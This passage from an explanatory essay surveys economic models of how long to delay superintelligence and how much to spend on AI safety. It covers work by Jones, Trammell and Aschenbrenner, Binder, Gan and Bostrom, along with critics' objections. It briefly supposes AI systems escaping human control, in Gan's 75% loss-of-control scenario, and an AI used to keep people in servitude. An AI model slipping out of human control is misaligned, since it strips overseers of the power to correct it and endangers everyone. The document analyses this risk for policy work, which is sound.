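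In 2024 Ord added that the value of advancing all progress by a year depends on how human history ends. If an asteroid will destroy humanity on a fixed date, advancing progress means humanity loses a year at today's standard of living and gains one at the much higher final standard. If humanity will destroy itself a century after inventing some weapon, advancing progress also brings the end forward by a year, so humanity loses the year at today's standard without gaining one later. Since nobody knows which kind of ending to expect, Ord thought the long-run case for general progress was weak.

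Ord's comparison assumes that faster progress doesn't change how history ends, but it might also change whether a catastrophe happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this possibility formally in *Existential Risk and Growth* and credit Ord with noticing it too. Their argument depends on how people trade safety against wealth, which the economist Charles Jones has modelled most directly for AI.

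### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by about 10% for each year it runs, and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner who cares about everyone equally chooses how many years, T, to run it. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. The planner maximises

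expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, c₀ is today's consumption, and u(c) is how much well-being a person gets from consuming c, with death counted as zero. The planner should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI gives people 10% more to consume, at the cost of a 1% chance of losing everything. With these numbers the exchange is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. For the average American it is now worth about six times, or $250,000 against consumption of about $40,000.

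As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to extra consumption. How quickly this happens depends on a parameter, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, however rich they already are. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. Jones's results for a 1% yearly risk are:

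| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Two planners can therefore agree about the danger, yet one may want to run the AI for 40 years and the other for less than five. The estimate of danger also matters a great deal. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so the planner never starts, whatever γ is.

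Jones made up the 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off. He also points out that someone very poor gains much more from extra consumption than someone rich, and so has more reason to take the gamble.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt the AI. If they survive, either growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. The AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept in each case.

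| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extinction risk, because well-being has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. The value of a longer life has no such ceiling, because each extra year of good life is worth about as much as any other. Years of life are also what extinction takes away.

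The size of the effect depends on how the planner discounts the future. In Jones's baseline, the discount rate is 2% a year, half of which comes from the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of well-being worth a third more. A 75% chance of that more valuable stream is worth as much as the original stream for certain, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of about 25% for longer lives alone. Faster growth raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points.

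Giving more weight to the future makes the result even more extreme. As the discount rate falls towards zero, the acceptable risk also falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, much as Bostrom's argument would suggest, but it can rise above 90% if AI does. Jones illustrates this with a population in which the same number of people are born every year forever. If AI doubles their lifespans, it doubles the number alive at any time, so a planner who counts everyone equally would accept a 50% chance of extinction to get this.

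Bostrom and Jones both count future people, yet Bostrom would accept a delay of millions of years to reduce risk by one percentage point. They differ because Jones's planner must adopt the AI now or never. If the planner refuses, every future generation will have short lives, whereas with a delay lives would be short only until people adopted the AI.

Adding a delay to Jones's model shows that the benefits of AI can justify a large extinction risk even when waiting would be better. Suppose that γ = 2, AI brings 10% growth and longer lives, and the risk is 20% today but five years of safety work would halve it. Adopting the AI now gives about 13% more expected welfare than never adopting it, so Jones's planner would adopt it. Adopting it after five years gives about 24% more than never adopting it.

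Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. A 2024 forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added such a pause to his model. A 2025 correction reported an error in the code for choosing the best pause and showed that pausing is optimal in some cases after all.

The doubling of life expectancy is also an assumption, and it is much more optimistic than the forecast of LEAP's experts, who expect rapid progress to add ten years.

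### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If AI is coming anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

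How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if nobody cares about future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises this to 29.5%.

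Jones also varied how soon the danger comes, so this is one of the few models that connect timelines to a policy. The third column is the yearly spending multiplied by the number of years.

| Years until the danger | Share of GDP spent each year | Total spending, in years of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.8 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.62% |

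If AI arrives sooner, society should spend more each year, but it still does less safety work in total and faces more danger at the end. McAleese described the same effect in terms of years of research rather than money. The real effect is probably larger than the table shows, because Jones assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of safety however quickly people spend it. Hiring and training thousands of safety researchers in five years would be harder than doing it in twenty.

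Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, typically because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. A high P(doom) therefore justifies the spending only if the spending would reduce the risk enough. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and safety research is hopeless has no reason in this model to fund that research, though they may have a strong reason to want AI stopped.

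### Getting through a dangerous period faster

In Jones's models, a world without advanced AI is safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume instead that existing technology already creates some danger every year. If that danger stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and if it never falls, extinction is certain eventually. Humanity can have a long future only by reaching a safer state. If the danger depends only on which technologies exist, faster technological progress means spending less time in dangerous states.

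Growth may eventually make the world safer. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Yearly risk would rise at first and fall later, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern some economists see in pollution. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is above 1.

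In their main example, the risk is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. If all technology suddenly leapt ten years ahead, humanity would skip ten years of risk totaling about 1.1%, and its chance of survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small compared with the danger of advanced AI, and it would disappear if the leap also made AI just 1.1 percentage points more likely to kill everyone. McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers this risk by one percentage point. If that is right, bringing superintelligence forward without the research would do much more harm than good.

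The conclusion therefore depends on whether safety advances along with the rest of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast other technology advances. Faster growth in the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* similarly argues that if transformative AI could come soon, spending a few years developing protective technologies first could be quite valuable.

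The argument also changes if the danger comes from inventing new technologies, not from living with them. Suppose that society goes through the same series of inventions twice as fast:

- If the yearly danger depends only on which technologies exist, the total danger halves.
- If each invention carries a fixed risk, the total stays the same.
- If working twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous, for instance because people have less time to learn from mistakes, the total doubles.

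Much of the fear of AI concerns the second and third cases. For example, living with today's AI for longer hardly adds to the danger from Byrnes's brain-like AI.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business blog, took this to show that a technological pause only lengthens humanity's exposure to danger. But a passage quoted in the article leaves open the possibility that growth can be too fast. If the safest speed is above zero, permanent stagnation is a mistake, but AI could still be moving faster than that speed now.

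Readers of Aschenbrenner's earlier work doubted that wealth would make people safer from AI. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of his first draft, argued that countries would build dangerous weapons however rich they were, because they fear being conquered. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* includes another objection, that the argument may fail if the peak of danger is very high, as it could be with AGI. People who have not yet reached the peak might do better to lower it, by putting a larger share of resources into safety, than to get past it faster.

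Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider a less hopeful possibility, in which the side effects of growth keep increasing. In one version, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the yearly risk of extinction. Consumption doubles about every 35 years at 2% growth and about every seven years at 10%, so the risk rises faster when growth is faster. Because the risk never falls, extinction comes eventually at either rate, but sooner at 10%.

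### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder's 2021 model leaves out consumption and asks only how to give humanity the best chance of a good long-run future. People can build a superintelligence whenever they like. If it is aligned, humanity is safe for good, and if not, everyone dies. Until they build it, background risk accumulates. If they wait until year t:

chance of success = chance of surviving until t × chance that an AI built at t is aligned

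Waiting lowers the chance of surviving the background risk until superintelligence is built, but it also gives safety research time to raise the chance of alignment. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional increase in the chance of alignment exceeds the yearly background risk. Suppose the danger from building a superintelligence is 20% now and research reduces it by a tenth each year. After a year the danger is 18%, so the chance of alignment has risen from 80% to 82%, a proportional increase of 2.5%. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is clearly right.

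The gains shrink as the remaining danger does. When background risk and the rate of safety progress are both constant, people should build the superintelligence once the danger has fallen to

background risk ÷ (background risk + rate of safety progress)

which here is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 10), or about 1%. Getting there from 20% takes about 28 years. Building now gives an 80% chance of success, while waiting 28 years gives about 96%, after allowing for other disasters in the meantime.

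Today's P(doom) doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects how long people should wait but not what level of danger is low enough to stop waiting. Someone whose P(doom) starts at 5% should wait about 15 years. But if safety research reduces the danger by only a thousandth each year, the acceptable danger rises to 50%. A person could then think that superintelligence has a 40% chance of killing everyone and still want it now, because waiting would achieve almost nothing.

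Timelines matter in Binder's model because they determine how much safety work people have done by the time they can build the AI. If that work depends mainly on calendar years, an early arrival means a longer wait afterwards. If Amodei is right that it depends more on having advanced systems to study, an early arrival means much less lost safety work, and the valuable time to pause is just before the systems become dangerous.

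Binder's rule also explains why some governments might go ahead too soon. A government that fears destruction by its enemies might estimate its own background risk at 1% a year, and would then accept a danger of about 9%. It would ignore most of the harm to everyone else. Binder notes that sharing a new safety technique could therefore increase the total risk, if it made the danger just low enough for such a government to go ahead.

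### Pacing AI when nobody knows how well safety research works

Applying Binder's rule requires knowing how fast safety research reduces the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without that knowledge. The paper covers the period from the automated coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for fully automated programming, to AI that outdoes the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, which supposes that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

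Slowing AI development helps only if safety research during the extra time makes later models less dangerous. Some of the danger comes from each advance in capability, and spreading the advances over more months doesn't reduce it. The rest comes from having a powerful model in use, and a slower schedule lengthens the time it is in use.

Gan's regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below about 1.6% for each of three companies, and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety research, merely running the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so research must halve the risk nearly six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, this would take about 17 months at the rate Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The regulator has 30 months in total. If safety research is less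 than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

In one policy that comes fairly close to that limit, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original AI development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can follow the schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. This works if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the total risk is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

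The 8% rests on a chain of judgments that nobody has measured, so it is not a forecast. The timing of the danger is probably more robust. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, because capability rises fastest at the end. If that is roughly right, a year of safety work before those months is much more useful than a year added afterwards, and a regulator who waits for clear signs of danger may have very little time left.

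Gan also ran the model with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The required productivity of safety research stayed the same only because the limit on monthly risk fell in the same proportion. If the regulator left the limit at its original level, a lower P(doom) would make both promises easier to keep.

### Whether extinction can have a price

Jones values the risk of extinction by adding up what people would pay to avoid small risks to their own lives. A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random tenth of the population both give each person a 10% chance of dying, so his models treat them as equally bad. He acknowledges that many people would think the first is worse, and that a planner who agreed would accept less risk. One reason to think it worse is that extinction would leave no survivors to mourn the dead and rebuild.

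Some people conclude that no finite amount of consumption could make up for extinction. But humanity could also go extinct without advanced AI, which weakens this as an argument for stopping AI. In Binder's model, a planner who values only survival still builds a superintelligence once the danger has fallen to about 1%.

Refusing to set a price would also require people to give up almost any amount of wealth for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that would require such sacrifices from the present generation. They think governments don't need that argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's estimates of safety spending support this view, since most of them give no weight to future generations.

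The choice of whose lives to count matters more for deciding how fast to develop AI than for deciding how much to spend on safety. Even a selfish taxpayer gains from making AI safer, but someone with a fatal disease may not live to benefit from a ten-year delay.

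## Models that count only people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for a chance at those cures, and how long they should wait for safety research to reduce the risk first. He takes the person-affecting view and counts only people already alive, whereas in his astronomical waste argument he counted everyone who might ever live.

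He compares the choice to risky heart surgery, where the patient may die on the operating table but will die within months without the operation. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but a person who declines to play is safe, whereas people alive today still face death from ageing if superintelligence isn't built.

### Now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence immediately or never build one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of failure, x, satisfies

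(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97%.

The general rule also allows for changes in how good life is. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance afterwards, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

The limit is far stricter if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because it cures many diseases but not ageing:

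| Remaining life if the launch succeeds | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The ten extra years that LEAP's experts expect from rapid AI progress would justify a risk of at most 20%, which shows how much the 97% figure depends on extraordinary medical success. This doesn't refute the 1,400-year figure, because the experts were not forecasting the effects of a superintelligence. Bostrom considers that figure conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

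An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. One commenter imagined that only 3,000 billionaires live to 1,400, which would add about four hours to the average person's life. A less extreme case, in which a tenth of humanity gets the treatment and everyone else's lives stay the same, is more troubling for the rule. Average life expectancy would rise to 176 years if the launch succeeded, so launching would raise the average at any risk of death up to 77%, even though nine people in ten would take that risk and gain nothing.

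The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people could use an AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

#### Killing most people to benefit a few

In a footnote, Bostrom allows that P(doom) could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the rule would then approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which the commenter thought almost everyone would find horrible. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the original gamble, a 97% chance that everyone dies, even worse, because the certain killing would leave survivors who could have children.

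Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. The killing would also leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

Bostrom's reply defends the 97% figure well, since that figure is only a claim about an average. It is a weaker defence of his fuller models, which also add up gains and losses across people. As the commenter noted, under Bostrom's timing rule, people who start with a 50% risk and reduce it by 5% a year should launch when the risk is still 32%.

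### How long to wait

People may not have to choose between now and never. In Bostrom's second model they can postpone the launch while researchers make it safer. Suppose the risk, P, falls at a steady proportional rate k. Waiting another year then changes the average person's life expectancy in three ways:

- The lower risk adds k × P × 1,400 years.
- The person gets one more year of ordinary life before the gamble.
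- They may die before the launch, which costs m₀ × (1 − P) × 1,400 years.

Waiting is worthwhile until the cost equals the gains, which happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (k + m₀)

Suppose people can expect to live another 40 years at the mortality rate before superintelligence and 1,400 years at the rate after it. Then m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ is 1/1,400. Suppose also that the risk starts at 50% and k is 10% a year. Waiting a year adds 70 years of life expectancy through lower risk and one year of ordinary life, but subtracts 17.5 years, so people should wait. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, waiting another year would add about 28 years and subtract about 28, so they should launch.

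| k | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | None |
| 10% a year | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 50% a year | 4.6% | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's published waits for the last two rows are slightly different, at 9.4 and 3.9 years, because he measures progress by how much the risk falls over a whole year. A continuous rate of 50% cuts the risk by only 39% in a year, since each month's reduction applies to a smaller remaining risk. Halving the risk every year requires a k of 69%, which gives the 3.9-year wait. A commenter in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the model and reproduced the basic table apart from one misprint. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3.

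Bostrom's rule is nearly the same as Binder's in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder compares safety progress with the yearly risk that humanity destroys itself in some other way, while Bostrom compares it with the yearly risk that a person dies of any cause. That risk is 2.5%, compared with 0.1% in the earlier example of Binder's rule. In that example, where the danger started at 20%, Bostrom's rule would cut the wait from 28 years to eight months.

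#### Why slow and fast safety progress both favour an early launch

If safety research achieves very little, people die faster than the research makes the launch safer. With a starting risk of 50%, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 2.4% a year. If research is very productive, the risk soon becomes small and waiting longer adds little. The best wait is 1.7 years when the risk falls by 90% a year, and just under one year when it falls by 99%. From the same starting risk, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

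As in Binder's model, pessimism about safety research is therefore a reason to launch sooner, unless the launch is extremely dangerous and research can't make it safer. When research can't reduce the risk (k = 0), the choice is again between launching now and never launching, and people should never launch if the risk is above 97%.

#### Two assumptions that shorten the wait

All these waits depend on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 years of life. If success added only 20 years, people who start with a 50% risk should wait about 20 years when k is 10%, and about 74 years when k is 1%. With 1,400 years, they should launch immediately when k is 1%.

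The model's constant death rate also overstates how many people would die during a wait of a few years. At 2.5% a year, 22% of the people alive today, or about 1.8 billion, would die in the next ten years. The real figure is about 600 million, or less than 8%. The average person does have roughly 40 years left, as the model assumes, but most deaths come towards the end of that time. The real death rate is now about 0.8% a year and will rise as the people now alive grow older. At 1% a year, the best wait starting from a 50% risk with k at 10% would be about 18 years, nearly twice as long as in the table.

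### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year, so Bostrom adds a discount rate, usually 3% a year. Discounting shrinks the value of 1,400 years to about 33 years, and that of 40 years to about 18. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting also makes people wait longer. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and from nothing to 29 years if it falls by only a hundredth each year.

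By contrast, if life after superintelligence were twice as good, the acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would rise from 44% to 72%, and the 11.3-year wait would shrink to 6.7 years. Further improvements would have less and less effect. Even if life became infinitely good, people would still wait about 3.6 years to have the best chance of reaching it.

A higher discount rate favors a shorter wait when the future is much better than the present. If life will be twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, but if life will be no better, the same change lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 years.

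Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics, which imply that doubling someone's years makes their life only about 67% more valuable. Adding this risk aversion to the 3% discount rate and the doubled quality of life raises the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. People would then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

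In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people want anything like this. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. This is his guess rather than a survey result, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. But estimates based on choices between ordinary lifespans are weak evidence about how people value centuries of extra life, and the model's results depend mostly on those centuries.

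### Age and priority for the worst off

The best time to launch differs from person to person. Suppose again that the risk is 50% and k is 10% a year. For someone with eight years left, the rule gives an acceptable risk of 55%, so they should want a launch now. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Even that is probably too short for a healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is already at the level Bostrom hopes superintelligence would bring to everyone. Until their risk of death starts to rise, such a person loses almost nothing by waiting, so almost any steady safety progress is worth waiting for.

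One commenter complained that the paper takes the viewpoint of someone over 60 who has cancer and no family. This is unfair to the paper's discussion, where Bostrom says plainly that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. The complaint applies better to the numbers, since a 2.5% yearly chance of death is typical of people in their early seventies in rich countries.

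Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. He thinks this favours an earlier launch, because people with bad lives have less to lose and more to gain, and many of the old and sick can't wait for better odds. He also finds that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

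The result depends on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, the old get priority and should want speed. If it is people who have lived only a short time so far, the young get priority and should want delay. Bostrom rejects the second measure using an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the child has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

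The wait would lengthen most under a "full cup" view, which holds that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and that further years add little. The old would then gain little from superintelligence, while the young would lose the years that matter if a launch failed. Bostrom suspects that people find this view plausible because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they valued even years of poor health highly.

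### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that people could launch AGI today. Bostrom then distinguishes the time until AGI is possible from any deliberate pause before people deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Amodei reasons the same way when he argues that current models are a "gold mine" for safety research.

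In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years, and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years of a pause then cut the risk by 48%, more than the 40% cut that researchers achieved in the previous ten years. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

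If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It would raise the risk at launch from 16% to 26%, because it skips the ten years of research that would otherwise come before AGI.

The exact lengths of these pauses come mostly from the assumptions. Pauses of about four months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because he assumes safety progress slows down at those points. The general advice to pause late is more robust, since it assumes only that research is most productive once the real system exists.

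The advice to hurry to AGI before pausing also assumes that reaching AGI sooner does not make it more dangerous, for instance by intensifying a race, and that whoever gets there first can pause without being overtaken. Bostrom notes that the leading company is now only a few months ahead. A company that hurried and then paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead before the pause ended, unless its rivals agreed to stop too.

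#### Timelines and the length of the pause

The scenarios also connect timelines to policy. The table gives the best pause for people who start with a risk of 80% and reduce it by 5% a year until AGI is possible:

| AGI becomes possible | Best pause before launch |
|---|---|
| Now | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 1.3 years |

As in Binder's model, the pause should be longer if AGI arrives earlier. Two people who agree about today's risk and about safety research could therefore want pauses of different lengths if they expect AGI at different times.

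#### Tests

A pause of fixed length can't be adjusted as people learn more. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and later after failures. When AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI is available now, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Tests help in both cases, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

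### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting for a safe launch, so a longer wait could be justified. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence might then lead to no more deaths than waiting ten years would now.

He also works out what happens if mortality falls to the 1,400-year level as soon as AGI is possible but before anyone deploys it. With AGI available now and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

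A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine is without AI. He models safety progress in detail, but his main results assume that only AI could greatly extend life. The objection seems right to me, because a 30-year-old who thinks anti-ageing medicine has a good chance of succeeding in the next 40 years has much less reason to gamble on AI.

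Other commenters suggested cryonics, which preserves people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, death before the launch need not be permanent. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a later launch, but he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up such medicine. He saw this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible, because people could then use the medical tools that AI had already made possible.

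Background dangers could also get worse, because systems close to AGI might help people make biological weapons or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a war. If the yearly death rate doubled once AGI was possible, the best pauses would be somewhat shorter.

### Pauses that go wrong

In these models, people can simply choose the launch date. In practice, a government or company would have to bring about the delay, and Bostrom lists many ways this could go badly. If a pause came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered. Work might move to secret projects or less careful countries. A national security exemption could shift AI development into the military. Enforcement might require a dangerous amount of government control. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, which would create the overhang that OpenAI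 worried about.

A temporary pause could also become permanent. People who are neither old nor sick might always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group of healthy people could be in charge. One commenter thought each generation that used Bostrom's own rule would recommend another three years' delay, but the rule sets a level of risk at which to launch, not a number of years. If people wait a year and the risk falls as expected, the remaining wait is a year shorter.

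Another commenter objected that most of the list describes pauses that fail, which doesn't show that a successful pause would be bad. That is true, but anyone campaigning for a pause has to consider what happens if they get a poor version. Bostrom briefly mentions possible benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research, but he gives the dangers far more space.

He is least worried about a leading developer using part of its lead for safety work, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers on his list. An international ban could prevent work from moving abroad, but it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. He thinks a short agreement between the United States and China to stop large training runs, verified by inspectors, might avoid some of these problems.

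### Future people, children and consent

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out people who do not exist yet. One commenter argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything for a small chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

Bostrom answered that he wanted to know what the person-affecting view implies. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, but not the whole truth. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The commenter replied that people can care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to extinction, which seems to describe most people much better.

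People with even a modest concern for future generations would wait much longer before launch. A commenter reworked Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. The same sacrifice added at least four years to the wait in every case in Bostrom's basic table. So we can't assume his results are roughly right for someone who cares mostly about people alive today and a little about everyone else.

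#### What people want for their families

People also care about things that a count of life-years leaves out. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit mentioned that people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and the world they live in to be one they can understand. Bostrom does discuss what family members want for each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch because her grandchildren have more time, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one so that she lives to see it. He thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out.

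Häggström replies that this covers only relatives who are already alive. A parent who hopes for grandchildren has a reason to avoid extinction that isn't measured by the lifespans of people alive today, and nothing in Bostrom's calculation offsets it. Participants in the discussion disagreed about how strong such wishes are. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not think extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another cited rules for storing nuclear waste, which protect people hundreds of years from now.

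#### Who should decide

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery. Patients normally decide whether to have an operation, but nobody has asked the 8 billion people whom superintelligence would affect. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

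Kulveit raised a similar complaint, and Bostrom replied that one can analyse a choice without settling who should make it. He expects the real decision will not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so he finds it more useful to ask how people should try to influence it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer the objection that a gamble can be wrong if the people exposed to it would refuse it, even if it would raise their life expectancy.

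Häggström also calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom reach a reckless conclusion and then say he isn't recommending it. Bostrom does say that his analysis by itself doesn't support any policy. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only on the person-affecting view, so a reader could easily take the paper as general advice to hurry.

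### How a high P(doom) can go with speed

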